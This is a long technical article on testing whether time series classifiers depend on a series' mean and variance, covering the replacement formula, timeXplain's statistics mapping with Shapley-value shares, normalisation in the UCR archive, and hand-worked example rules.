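# Using mean and variance replacements to test whether a time series classifier relies on global statistics

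## Level, spread and how to give a series new values of both

A time series is a list of measurements in order, usually taken at equal intervals, such as a patient's temperature every hour, the voltage across a circuit, or the position of a hand in successive frames of a video. Fulcher (2017) points out in *Feature-based time-series analysis* that the same format suits any ordered data, such as the widths of a tree's rings or the outline of an object. A time series classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort such lists into classes. Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016) define a classifier in *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* as a mapping from possible inputs to a probability distribution over the classes. A classifier might give a heart recording a probability of 0.8 for "healthy" and 0.2 for "heart failure", and a small change to the recording might shift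 these to 0.7 and 0.3 without changing the predicted class. In what follows, "output" means these probabilities.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which properties of a series a classifier relies on. Of two equally accurate classifiers, one may rely on the level of a series, meaning the average of its values, or on its spread, meaning their standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The other may rely on the shape, which is what remains after subtracting the level and dividing by the spread.

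The difference matters when the measuring equipment changes. *Sensor Drift Compensation Based on the Improved LSTM and SVM Multi-Class Ensemble* describes two common faults of gas sensors: zero drift, where the reading for no input moves away from its fixed value, and span drift, where the amplifier's conversion factor changes. Suppose a sensor ages until it responds with 80% of its old strength and adds 3 units to every reading, so that a reading of x becomes 0.8x + 3. Every recording keeps its shape, but a classifier that has learnt to report carbon monoxide whenever the average exceeds 20 will miss a recording that used to average 21, because it now averages 19.8.

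Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning*, ran a four-sensor chip continuously for 30 days and then tested how well their model identified the gases that failing lithium batteries give off. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100%, fell from 99.88% to 80.62%. A standard recurrent network, an LSTM, scored 35.50% on the aged sensors. Not all of their model's drop comes from changes in offset and gain, since the heaters also age and the model already had a built-in baseline correction.

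A good classifier may need to use level. A patient with a fever has a high average temperature, so a program that discarded the average would detect fevers poorly. A test can show whether a classifier uses level and spread, but whether it should use them depends on the problem.

### The replacement formula

The test is to change the level and spread of a series, keep its shape, and compare the classifier's outputs before and after. Each value goes through the same formula:

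new value = new level + new spread × (old value − old level) / old spread

The series 2, 4, 4, 6 has a level of 4. The deviations from the level are −2, 0, 0 and 2. Their squares add up to 8, and dividing by the four points gives a variance of 2, whose square root is the spread, 1.41. To double the spread and move the level to 10, we double each deviation and add it to 10, which gives 6, 10, 10, 14.

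This operation is called a replacement, and the new level and spread are the replacement values. The tester can choose them by hand or take them from a background set, which is a collection of other series. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) proposed such a procedure in *timeXplain* as part of a larger framework for explaining classifiers.

When calculating spread, some authors divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of points, as Rakthanmanon, Campana and colleagues (2012) do in *Searching and Mining Trillions of Time Series Subsequences under Dynamic Time Warping*. Others, including Fulcher, divide by one less, which would make the spread of the example 1.63. Either convention works if the tester uses it throughout. Measuring the old spread one way and the new spread the other slightly stretches or shrinks every series, and the error is not negligible for short series.

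Multiplying out the brackets shows that the formula multiplies every value by one positive number and then adds a constant. Zero drift and span drift change a sensor's readings in the same way. A replacement can therefore imitate any fault of this kind, and a tester who knows roughly how far the sensors drift can choose replacement values to match.

### What a replacement preserves and what it changes

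Giving a series a new mean and variance doesn't change the order of its values from smallest to largest, or the positions of its peaks and troughs. Skewness, the lopsidedness of the values around their average, also stays the same, because its definition divides the cubed deviations by the cube of the spread. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a delayed copy of itself, doesn't change either, because Fulcher's formula subtracts the mean from every value and divides by the variance. Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023), in *Never a Dull Moment*, note that all 22 features in a widely used collection called catch22 are insensitive to mean and variance.

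A good deal besides the mean and variance does change, however, as the worked example shows.

| Quantity | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 6, 10, 10, 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 | 10 |
| Spread | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Minimum and maximum | 2 and 6 | 6 and 14 |
| Range | 4 | 8 |
| Steepest step | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of squares | 72 | 432 |
| Upward crossings of the value 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Position of the highest value | fourth | fourth |
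| Skewness | 0 | 0 |
| Autocorrelation at a delay of one step | 0 | 0 |

A classifier that only checks whether a series ever exceeds 12 will give different outputs for the two columns, although it computes neither a mean nor a variance. No choice of replacement values avoids this problem entirely, because the maximum of a series equals its level plus its spread times the maximum of its shape. Changing the level while holding the spread and shape fixed therefore changes the maximum too.

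A Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies, also separates level from spread. The version Fulcher gives computes each component by multiplying the values by a wave of the chosen frequency, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the number of points. At frequency zero the "wave" is just the number 1, so the component is the sum of the values divided by that square root, which is 16 / 2 = 8 for the series 2, 4, 4, 6. This component depends only on the level. The power of a component is its squared size, and the powers of all the components add up to the sum of squares, which is 72 in the example. Frequency zero accounts for 64 of this. The other three components have powers of 2, 4 and 2, which add up to 8, the variance times the number of points.

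The level is the zero-frequency component, and the variance is the total power of all the other frequencies. After the replacement, the zero-frequency power is 400 and the other three powers are 8, 16 and 8. Each of those three has grown fourfold, so their shares of the variance are still a quarter, a half and a quarter. A replacement can change the level and the total power of the other frequencies, but not how that power is divided among them. A test that swaps only the other frequencies between series, as one of timeXplain's frequency procedures does, therefore leaves the level unchanged.

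### Flat and nearly flat series

The formula divides by the old spread, so it is undefined for a constant series, whose spread is zero. One can still change the level of such a series, but there is no sensible way to give it a new spread because it has no shape to preserve.

Nearly constant series are riskier than constant ones because the formula still returns an answer. Suppose a sensor at rest reads 5.00, 5.01, 5.00, 4.99. The variation in the last digit is probably noise, and the spread is about 0.007. Giving the series a spread of 1 multiplies that variation by roughly 141, producing swings of 1.41 above and below the level. The classifier then receives noise as large as a real pattern, and if its output changes, the change may have little to do with spread itself. Adding a small constant to the old spread before dividing reduces the amplification, but the altered series then misses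 its target spread. Rounding may also erase the shape of a strongly varying series that is given a very small new spread. It is sensible to set a minimum spread in advance and report how many series fall below it.

### Normalising each series or the whole dataset

Replacing a series' level with 0 and its spread with 1 is called z-normalisation. Many people who train classifiers routinely do this to every series separately. Others compute one mean and one standard deviation from the whole dataset and apply them to every series, which is also called z-normalisation. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) distinguishes dataset-level normalisation, which computes the shift and scale once, from instance-level normalisation, which computes them afresh for each stretch of data. The dataset-wide scheme in *Insights into LSTM Fully Convolutional Networks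 for Time Series Classification* (2019) computes the mean and standard deviation from the training series alone and applies them to the test series as well.

If a dataset consists of the two series 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6, 10, 10, 14, normalising each separately turns both into −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41, so they can no longer be told apart. The dataset as a whole has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3.74. Normalising with those values instead gives the first series a level of −0.80 and a spread of 0.38, and the second a level of 0.80 and a spread of 0.76. This changes the units but keeps the differences between the series.

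If a classifier z-normalises each series as its first step, replacing the level and spread of any series with any new values therefore cannot change the output. This property is called invariance under replacement. The exceptions are flat series, a new spread of zero and rounding. Reading the code is enough to establish the property, without an experiment. Dataset-wide normalisation does not guarantee it.

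A classifier without the guarantee is sensitive to level or spread if its output changes when a replacement changes them. It uses level or spread if it tells the classes apart by them. This is a stronger claim, which a changed output does not establish.

### The UCR archive

Much of the evidence on these matters comes from one collection of datasets, the UCR archive at the University of California, Riverside. According to *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018), the archive opened in 2002 with sixteen datasets, grew to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018, and at least a thousand published papers have used it. For most of its history, the maintainers supplied series that had each been z-normalised individually.

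Dau and colleagues explain why with GunPoint, a set of hand movements filmed on video. They concede that the absolute height of the hand would help a classifier a little on the existing recordings. But in later recordings the camera might zoom in, or an actor might stand closer or wear high heels, and a classifier that relied on raw height would perform much worse.

Rakthanmanon and colleagues, some of whom also maintain the archive, had quantified this problem. They used a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new series the label of the closest training series, and measured closeness by dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one series stretch in time to fit another. The classifier mislabelled 8.7% of the test series in the normalised GunPoint data. Randomly shifting each series by up to 10% raised the error rate to 32.6%, and randomly rescaling each by up to 10% raised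 it to 19.3%. They also report that shifts and rescalings of just 5% increased the error rate by at least half on all forty-five datasets then in the archive. The random shifts carried no information about the class, so the extra errors they caused reflect only the classifier's sensitivity to them.

Rakthanmanon and colleagues conclude that one must normalise every series separately and that normalising the dataset as a whole is not enough. This follows if levels vary for reasons unrelated to the class, but not for the fever patient. *Insights into LSTM Fully Convolutional Networks* recommends normalising the dataset as a whole, for the networks it examines, when an expert knows that the training set covers a wide range of types and amplitudes. *NP-Free* (2023) shows three series from a later GunPoint dataset, one of which looks plainly different from the other two until separate z-normalisation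 makes all three look alike. The pictures don't show whether the lost difference was related to the class labels.

By 2018 the maintainers had softened their position. They still believed that normalisation very rarely does harm, but they supplied raw data where possible for the 43 datasets added that year and promised to state where donors had already normalised the data.

Bagnall and colleagues found that some of the 85 older datasets were not correctly normalised, although *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) later described all 85 as z-normalised on arrival and some of the 43 newer ones as not. Coffee, a set of spectrographs, had not been normalised at all. The nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping had an error rate of 17.9% on the raw data and zero after normalisation. ECG200, a set of heart recordings, had been normalised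 incorrectly, so the sum of squares of a series identifies its class perfectly. Correct z-normalisation prevents this by making the sum of squares of every series equal to its number of points. A perfect score on ECG200 may therefore result from the normalisation error alone.

Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, downloaded the 143 single-variable problems that the successor repository held in May 2026 and found that they were still not consistently normalised. They z-normalised every series so that differences in mean and variance could not drive their results.

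Anyone running the replacement test on a dataset from the archive should first compute the level and spread of each stored series. If every training series has level 0 and spread 1, a classifier trained on them had no differences in level or spread to learn from. A replacement may still change the classifier's output, which would show sensitivity but not that the classifier uses either quantity to tell the classes apart.

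## The statistics mapping in timeXplain

When a replacement changes both the level and the spread of a series, the statistics mapping divides the resulting drop in the classifier's output between the two changes. The total drop alone doesn't show how much each one contributed. The mapping is one of three procedures in timeXplain, a framework that Mujkanovic and colleagues published in July 2020 and revised in November 2023.

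timeXplain explains one prediction at a time. It starts from a single series and the probability that the classifier gives it for one class, say 0.90 for "healthy". It then switches off parts of the series, runs the classifier again and records the new probability. A part earns a large share of the credit if the probability falls a lot without it, and a negative share if the probability rises. The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works whether or not anyone can inspect the classifier's code.

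Most classifiers cannot handle series with gaps or a different length, so switching a part off requires replacing it. A mapping is the rule that defines the parts and their replacements. It must return the original series when every part is switched on.

### Time slices, frequency bands and statistics

The time slice mapping cuts a series into consecutive stretches of nearly equal length. To switch off a stretch, it replaces it with the same stretch of another series, which may be a flat line at the average of the background set, random noise or a real recording. The frequency band mapping also divides each stretch into frequency bands, and either filters a band out or replaces it with the band of another series. The statistics mapping has only two parts, the mean and variance of the whole series.

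Mujkanovic and colleagues demonstrate the first two mappings on a hand movement from the GunPoint data. For a classifier that uses characteristic short segments, the dip after the actor lowered the arm received most of the credit. For WEASEL, a classifier that counts frequency patterns, low frequencies received credit while the actor drew and during the dip, and high frequencies received credit while the actor lowered the arm.

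Neither the time slice mapping nor the frequency band mapping can isolate the effect of a series' average. Suppose a classifier computes only the average, and we replace both values in the second half of 2, 4, 4, 6 with 7. The average rises from 4 to 5. If the output changes, the explanation attributes the change to the second half, although any other edit that raised the average by 1 would have had the same effect. Filtering out a frequency band causes a similar problem for variance, which it usually reduces.

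The statistics mapping was a late addition. Mujkanovic's bachelor's thesis, *Explaining the Predictions of Any Time Series Classifier* (2019), described only time slices and frequency bands. Even the revised paper describes the statistics mapping in just five sentences, so a tester has to fill in some details from the rest of the text.

### Two switches and four outputs

Each of the two switches can be on or off, which gives four versions of the series. The table shows them for the series 2, 4, 4, 6, with a replacement level of 10 and a replacement spread of 2.83. The outputs are invented for illustration.

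| Level | Spread | Series | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 0.90 |
| Replaced | Own | 8, 10, 10, 12 | 0.40 |
| Own | Replaced | 0, 4, 4, 8 | 0.85 |
| Replaced | Replaced | 6, 10, 10, 14 | 0.30 |

Replacing both the mean and the variance lowers the output by 0.60, from 0.90 to 0.30. To divide this drop between the two, we start from the last row and restore the series' own values one at a time.

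If we restore the level first, the output rises from 0.30 to 0.85, a gain of 0.55. Restoring the spread then adds 0.05. If we restore the spread first, the output rises from 0.30 to 0.40, a gain of 0.10, and restoring the level then adds 0.50. The level is therefore worth 0.55 in one order and 0.50 in the other. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so we take the average of the two:

share of level = ½ × [(0.85 − 0.30) + (0.90 − 0.40)] = 0.525

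share of spread = ½ × [(0.40 − 0.30) + (0.90 − 0.85)] = 0.075

The two shares add up to 0.60, the whole drop. In each order, the two gains together lead from 0.30 to 0.90, so they always add up to 0.60, and so do their averages.

These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. With more than two components, we average over all the orders in which we could switch them on. If there are m components, each combination in which k of the other m − 1 are already on gets a weight of k! × (m − k − 1)! / m!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. For two components, k is either 0 or 1 and the weight is ½ in both cases, which explains the ½ in the two formulas.

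The shares are calculated for one class at a time. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the shares for "heart failure" would be −0.525 and −0.075.

### Why two components need no sampling

The number of on/off combinations doubles with every component. Thirty time slices, the most that Mujkanovic and colleagues used in their experiments, have more than a billion combinations. They therefore used Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It runs the classifier on a random sample of combinations, 1,000 each time in these experiments, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model starts from the output with every component off and adds a fixed amount for each component that is on. These amounts estimate the Shapley values.

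With two components, we can run all four versions, so we don't need to estimate anything. The linear model then gives the same answer as the averages above. It has to match the outputs with both switches on and with both switches off, so the two amounts must add up to 0.60. Dividing the 0.60 into 0.525 and 0.075 brings the model as close as possible to the two middle outputs, 0.85 and 0.40, which get equal weight because each has one switch off.

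This gives predictions of 0.825 and 0.375 for the middle outputs, each too low by 0.025. These errors are unavoidable because the model uses the same effect for restoring the level whether or not the spread has been restored. In the example, restoring the level raises the output by 0.55 with the spread replaced and by 0.50 with the original spread. For some classification rules, these two effects differ much more, which makes the shares misleading, so a tester should report all four outputs along with the shares.

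### Average values or values from a real series

The shares depend on the replacement values as well as on the classifier. If the series had received a level of 4.1 instead of 10, the output might hardly have changed. Mujkanovic and colleagues offer two ways to obtain the values from a background set, and suggest using representative data, such as the test set, for that set.

With "synthetic void information", the statistics mapping gives the series the mean and variance averaged over the background set. The method assumes that these averages give the classifier as little information as possible about the class. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this the void information assumption and acknowledge that no artificial replacement satisfies it perfectly.

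The dataset's average level can be a very misleading replacement value. Suppose half the series in a dataset have level 0 and belong to class A, and the other half have level 10 and belong to class B. The average level is 5, which no series has. A classifier that separates the classes by level must have a boundary between 0 and 10, but the training data don't determine where. If the boundary is at 4, a series with its level replaced by 5 is classified as B. The replacement therefore changes the prediction for a series from class A, whose level gets a large share of the attribution, but not for a series from class B, whose level may get none. If the boundary is at 6, the results are reversed. The classifier relies on level equally for both classes, and the attributions differ only because of which side of the boundary the "neutral" value falls on.

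The alternative, "authentic opposing information", draws one real series at random from the background set and uses its level and spread. The shares then describe how the classifier distinguishes the original series from that one. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that this is easier to interpret because the tester knows exactly what replaced the original values. In the example, a series from class A that receives the level of a series from class B will change class no matter where between 0 and 10 the boundary lies.

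But a draw may also come from class A, and replacing a level of 0 with another level of 0 changes nothing. For this reason, timeXplain recommends repeating the calculation with several draws and averaging the shares. Its time slice experiments used ten draws.

Averaging can hide a classifier's sensitivity to a statistic when the series in the background set differ a lot from each other. Suppose a series has a level of 5, and its probability for some class rises by 0.2 when it receives a level of 0 and falls by 0.2 when it receives a level of 10. With the spread unchanged, the two draws give the level shares of −0.2 and 0.2, which average to zero even though the classifier is sensitive to level. Mujkanovic and colleagues use the term "background set homogeneity" for the requirement that the series be fairly similar, and they warn that results may vary between runs without it.

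Their advice for very mixed background sets is to fall back on the averages. Averages do give the same answer every time, but for level this advice seems doubtful to me​

An average is most likely to be a value that no series has when the background set is mixed. With only two numbers to replace, a tester can do better by using every series in the background set in turn and looking at all the resulting shares instead of just their average. Each background series requires three altered versions, and the unaltered series only has to be run once, so a set of 100 series takes 301 runs of the classifier.

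### Splitting the background set by class

Random draws favour the most common class. Suppose a classifier gives class A a probability of 0.9 when the level is below 5 and 0.1 otherwise. The background set contains 90 series from class A, all with a level of 0, and 10 from class B, all with a level of 10. We test a series from class A.

Nine draws in ten leave the output at 0.9, and one in ten lowers it to 0.1. Although this classifier uses only the level, the average share attributed to level is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which suggests that level hardly matters.

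Mujkanovic and colleagues solve this by splitting the background set by class. They calculate the shares for each background class and average them with equal weight. In the example, the share of level is 0 against class A and 0.8 against class B, so the average is 0.4. They recommend always splitting the background set, because doing so almost always improved the results in their time slice experiments.

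The average still includes the series' own class, and classes that don't differ in level dilute the average. If only one of ten classes had a level of 10, the share would be back at 0.08. The separate figures for each background class are therefore more informative than the final average. In the first version of the paper, Mujkanovic and colleagues left the meaning of these figures, especially negative ones, to future work.

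### Credit for something the classifier doesn't compute

Every mapping relies on a third assumption, that the classifier bases its decisions on the kind of property the mapping switches off. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this the feature space assumption. In their example, a tester applies the time slice mapping to a classifier that uses only frequencies. Removing a slice that contains a spike weakens certain frequencies, and if this changes the output, the slice gets credit that belongs to the frequencies.

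The same thing can happen with the statistics mapping. If a classifier only checks whether a series ever exceeds 12, level may still receive a large share of the attribution. A large share therefore shows that the classifier's output is sensitive to changes in level, but not that the classifier uses level itself.

Mujkanovic and colleagues note that a user may need to know something about the classifier to choose a suitable mapping. This is awkward for a test meant to find out whether a classifier relies on level and spread at all. In the first version, they called developing a technique to detect and remove such false credit the most important task for future work, but the revised version doesn't provide one.

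### Two formulas for the average variance

The first version of the paper calculates the average variance using each value's distance from the grand mean, which is the average of all values in all series in the background set. The revised version instead uses each value's distance from the mean of its own series.

In the earlier example, half the series in the background set have a level of 0 and half have a level of 10, so the grand mean is 5. If every series has a spread of 1, the squared distance of a value from the grand mean is on average 1 + 25 = 26. The 1 comes from variation within a series, and the 25 is the squared distance between the series' level and the grand mean. The first formula therefore gives a replacement spread of √26, or about 5.1. The revised formula leaves out the 25 and gives a spread of 1.

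Every series in this set has the same spread, so spread cannot help to separate the classes. With the revised formula, replacing the spread leaves the series unchanged, and spread gets zero credit. With the first formula, the replacement stretches the series to about five times its normal size. A series with a level of 0 and a highest value of 2 would then reach 10.2, and many classifiers would respond to that. Spread would get credit only because the series differ in level.

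The revised formula is clearly the better choice for the statistics mapping, but the first may still suit another purpose. Mujkanovic and colleagues introduce the variance as a setting for the random noise that fills a switched-off time slice, and one might well want that noise to cover the whole range of values in the dataset.

The statistics mapping has two minor peculiarities. It averages variances rather than standard deviations, so if half the series have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 3, the replacement standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, rather than 2. It also divides by one less than the number of points when calculating each series' variance, so a tester should calculate the original standard deviation the same way.

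### What the experiments covered

Neither version of the paper evaluates the statistics mapping. For the first version, Mujkanovic and colleagues trained eight classifiers on 33 datasets from the UCR archive and measured how similar the classifiers' explanations were, using time slices and frequency bands. For the revised version, they trained seven classifiers on 61 datasets and used only time slices. They say they left out the frequency bands for lack of space, but give no reason for leaving out the statistics mapping.

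The revised experiments tested whether the importance assigned to a slice of a series matches how much the classifier's output changes when that slice is replaced with something very different. Replacing slices with the overall mean or with noise of the overall variance worked best for most classifiers. Mujkanovic and colleagues still recommend real series as the default replacement because they are easiest to interpret and scored nearly as well.

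These results don't carry over to level and spread, because replacing a slice with a flat line removes the shape of that slice, while replacing a series' level with an average one leaves the shape of the whole series intact. The first version of timeXplain said that the advantage of real series, which other researchers' earlier experiments had suggested for time slices, would probably extend to the statistics mapping. It didn't test this, and timeXplain's own later results for time slices were less favourable to real series. The measures in the revised paper couldn't have settled this either, because they score the credit given to particular moments in a series, and level and spread don't belong to any one moment.

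The UCR archive would also have been poorly suited to testing the statistics mapping, because so many of its series are already z-normalised. If every series has a level of 0 and a spread of 1, the replacement values from the background set are 0 and 1 too. The four versions of the series are then identical, so the classifier gives the same output for each and both shares are zero. This happens even for a classifier whose output would change sharply if the level moved to 0.1.

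The only remaining effect comes from the choice of divisor. For a series of 150 points, dividing by 149 instead of 150 gives a replacement spread of 1.003, which stretches the series by about a third of a percent. Shares of zero on such data don't show whether a classifier is invariant. To test how it responds to a different level or spread, the tester has to choose replacement values by hand or take them from raw recordings.

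### Later methods with similar components

The closest later method is C-SHAP, which Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) introduced in *C-SHAP for time series*. It gives Shapley values to components that people can easily interpret, such as a series' trend, its frequency components and changes in its variance. For classifiers trained on ordinary series, the components must recombine into the exact original series. Level, spread and shape meet this condition. Jutte and colleagues applied C-SHAP to recognising types of movement and predicting how long machinery will last.

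Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, used it on a neural network that tells from the electric current a small computer draws whether the computer is operating normally, has a broken fan, or has an inadequate power supply. They split the current into five components: "Levels", "Peaks", "Scale", and slow and fast fluctuations. Five switches have only 32 combinations, so they could calculate the Shapley values exactly, as one can with two switches.

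The replacements came from real training recordings, five from each of six operating scenarios. Components were not replaced with zeros because a recording without any fast fluctuations would be unrealistic. Replacements can produce unrealistic series in other ways too, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

"Levels" had the greatest influence on the network's output, followed by fast fluctuations and peaks, while "Scale" mattered less. Jutte and Odyurt then compared this with the data and found that the classes differed in level but overlapped, and that many of the network's errors fell within the overlap. Between 0.680 and 0.685 most training examples were normal, and between 0.685 and 0.700 most came from the computer with the broken fan. This comparison is much better evidence than the Shapley values alone that the network uses level, because it connects the network's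 errors to the levels of the classes.

They concluded that the network needed more context and lengthened its input from 100 to 400 points. Its accuracy rose from 83.78% to 92.3%, and the influence of "Levels" rose too. But a longer input contains more information of every kind, so the improvement doesn't prove that level was responsible.

The study's components also differ from the mean and variance in the statistics mapping. "Levels" is a staircase of averages, with a new step wherever the current changes its behaviour. Replacing it changes the overall average of the series, but also the timing and height of the steps, which are part of the series' shape. "Scale" is the largest absolute value left after removing the levels and peaks. A single reading can determine it, whereas a standard deviation depends on every reading. The study therefore supports the general approach but doesn't test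 the statistics mapping itself.

### Software for running the test

The main software packages probably don't offer this test ready-made. For *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in December 2025 and narrowed 589 projects down to six frameworks that support time series. The six offer 51 explanation methods, 16 of them explicitly made for time series. timeXplain is not among the six frameworks, and none of the 51 methods replaces the mean or variance of a series. Only one of the methods can explain a prediction in terms of frequencies.

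The list does include LEFTIST, the earlier method from which timeXplain took the idea of drawing replacements from real series. It also includes Kernel SHAP, which a programmer could combine with a hand-written statistics mapping.

Peter and colleagues searched only GitHub and excluded projects that were little known, lacked adequate documentation or could not be installed as a Python package. They acknowledge some of these limits. The review does not include timeXplain, although Mujkanovic and colleagues published code for it on GitHub, so a tool can exist without appearing in the review.

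The test is fairly easy to implement without ready-made software, since it takes only the replacement formula, four runs of the classifier and two averages. Getting different implementations to produce the same results is harder. Peter and colleagues ran two implementations of the explanation method integrated gradients with the same settings on 443 heart recordings. The two rankings of which points mattered had an average correlation of −0.14, so they didn't agree at all. Two programs for the statistics mapping could give different results just as easily if one used the 2020 formula for the variance and the other used the 2023 formula. Anyone who publishes shares for level and spread should therefore also publish the replacement values, the background set they came from and whether the calculation treated the classes separately.

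## Five simple rules put through the test by hand

The shares for level and spread are easiest to judge when we already know how a classifier works. This section therefore uses a made-up example with one short series, one pair of replacement values and five rules simple enough to check by eye. The example can show how the test goes wrong, but not how often this happens with real classifiers.

The series is 10, 10, 10, 14, 10, 10, 10, 6, which has one peak followed by one trough. Its level is 10 and its spread is 2. The replacement values are a level of 20 and a spread of 1, which give these four versions:

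| Level | Spread | Series |
|---|---|---|
| Own (10) | Own (2) | 10, 10, 10, 14, 10, 10, 10, 6 |
| Replaced (20) | Own (2) | 20, 20, 20, 24, 20, 20, 20, 16 |
| Own (10) | Replaced (1) | 10, 10, 10, 12, 10, 10, 10, 8 |
| Replaced (20) | Replaced (1) | 20, 20, 20, 22, 20, 20, 20, 18 |

Each rule outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last two columns give the Shapley values, calculated as in the previous section.

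| Rule: output 1 if | Own level and spread | Level replaced | Spread replaced | Both replaced | Share of level | Share of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the level is above 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B: the peak comes before the trough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: any reading is above 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: the first reading is above 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
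| E: the level is below 15 or the spread is above 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For rule A, the test correctly assigns all the credit to level. The share is negative because the series' own level keeps the output at 0. If we had started with a series at level 20 and replaced its level with 10, the share would have been +1. The sign depends on the series and the replacement values, so it doesn't measure how much a rule relies on level.

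The test's result for rule B is also correct, since no replacement changes the order of the peak and the trough. But the two zeros alone would not have shown this. The rule "the level is above 5" depends only on the level, yet it also outputs 1 for all four versions and gets the same two zeros, because the replacement values never took the level below 5.

### Effects that cancel

Rule C computes neither a mean nor a standard deviation, yet in this test it appears to rely on both level and spread. Reducing the spread lowers the peak from 14 to 12, so no reading is above 13. Raising the level to 20 as well puts every reading above 13, and the output returns to 1.

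A tester who only replaced level and spread together would see no change in the output and might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The shares of −0.5 and 0.5 would prevent that mistake, but the tester might then wrongly conclude that the rule uses level and spread themselves.

Mujkanovic and colleagues warn about this false credit. In the first version of their paper, they pointed out that the statistics mapping needs fewer assumptions than the time slice mapping. Because it alters the whole series at once, it doesn't need the assumption that neighbouring points have similar influence. It still needs the feature space assumption, which rule C violates.

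Effects can also cancel within a single share. Under the rule "level times spread is between 15 and 30", the four versions have products of 20, 40, 10 and 20, so the outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Replacing either the level or the spread alone changes the output. But restoring the level raises the output by 1 when the spread is the original and lowers it by 1 when the spread is the replacement, so the level's share averages to zero. The spread's share is zero for the same reason, even though the rule depends only on level and spread.

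Critics of Shapley values have found similar failures in small Boolean functions, which turn a few yes/no inputs into a yes/no output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes functions in which a relevant input gets a value of zero while an irrelevant one gets credit. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one in 61.75% of the functions it examined. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends giving up the existing definition wherever rigour is essential and proposes a corrected one.

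The 61.75% figure doesn't apply to time series classifiers, because they are not random samples of Boolean functions. With only two components, a tester can also check the four outputs directly. Outputs of 1, 0, 0, 1 show that the rule depends on both components, even though both shares are zero.

### Two conditions that each suffice

Rule E's output changes only when both the level and the spread are replaced. Replacing the level alone leaves the spread above 1.5, and replacing the spread alone leaves the level below 15, either of which is enough to keep the output the same.

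Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that altering one component of a neural network at a time will systematically miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling a single unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words barely changed a language model's predictions. The paper attributes this to training, which had spread the same information over many units, and recommends removing the information from all of them at once.

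The statistics mapping does include a version with both components replaced, so it detects rule E's reliance on them and gives each half the credit. But the shares don't show that either condition would have been enough. Suppose we change "or" to "and", so that the rule requires a level below 15 and a spread above 1.5. The outputs become 1, 0, 0, 0, but the shares are still 0.5 and 0.5, so again only the four outputs distinguish the two rules. The difference could matter a great deal if a sensor's zero point drifts while its gain stays constant, because the "or" rule still outputs 1 when just one condition is lost, while the "and" rule doesn't.

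### One reading mistaken for the whole series

Rule D is harder to detect because even its four outputs match rule A's. It depends only on the first reading, which in this series happens to equal the level. A replacement therefore moves that reading to exactly the new level, whatever the new spread, so no choice of replacement values can distinguish the two rules on this series.

A different series can tell rules A and D apart. The series 17, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 also has a level of 10, with a spread of 2.65. With the same replacement values as before, rule A again outputs 0, 1, 0, 1, but rule D outputs 1, 1, 0, 1. Rule D's shares are now −0.5 for level and 0.5 for spread. A rule that depends on level alone must give spread a share of zero for every series, so this result shows that rule D doesn't depend on level alone. Rule C also outputs 1, 1, 0, 1 here because the first reading is also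 the highest, so both series are needed to tell all three rules apart.

A tester should therefore choose series with varied shapes. If the same position lies close to the level in every series, adding more series won't remove the confusion.

Rules like D may well succeed on real datasets. For each of 112 datasets from the UCR archive, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, applied one random reordering to every series in the dataset, so that, for example, the first reading always moved to position 40. They then retrained two classifiers on each dataset: MiniRocket, which looks for short patterns, and one that used the catch22 features. Accuracy rose, or it fell by no more than the variation between runs, on 38 datasets with MiniRocket and 36 with catch22.

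The reordering destroys local patterns but keeps corresponding readings lined up across series, so a retrained classifier can learn to look at position 40 for a reading that was at position 1. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Strawberry dataset, whose series are spectra. Each position always stands for the same wavelength, so the data are really a table with one column per wavelength.

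Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the archive and counted 49 whose values aren't ordered in time, such as spectra and outlines of shapes. They also note that whoever prepared the data often aligned the series to a common starting point. They conclude from the reordering experiment that classifiers solve roughly a third of the tasks using aligned values instead of order.

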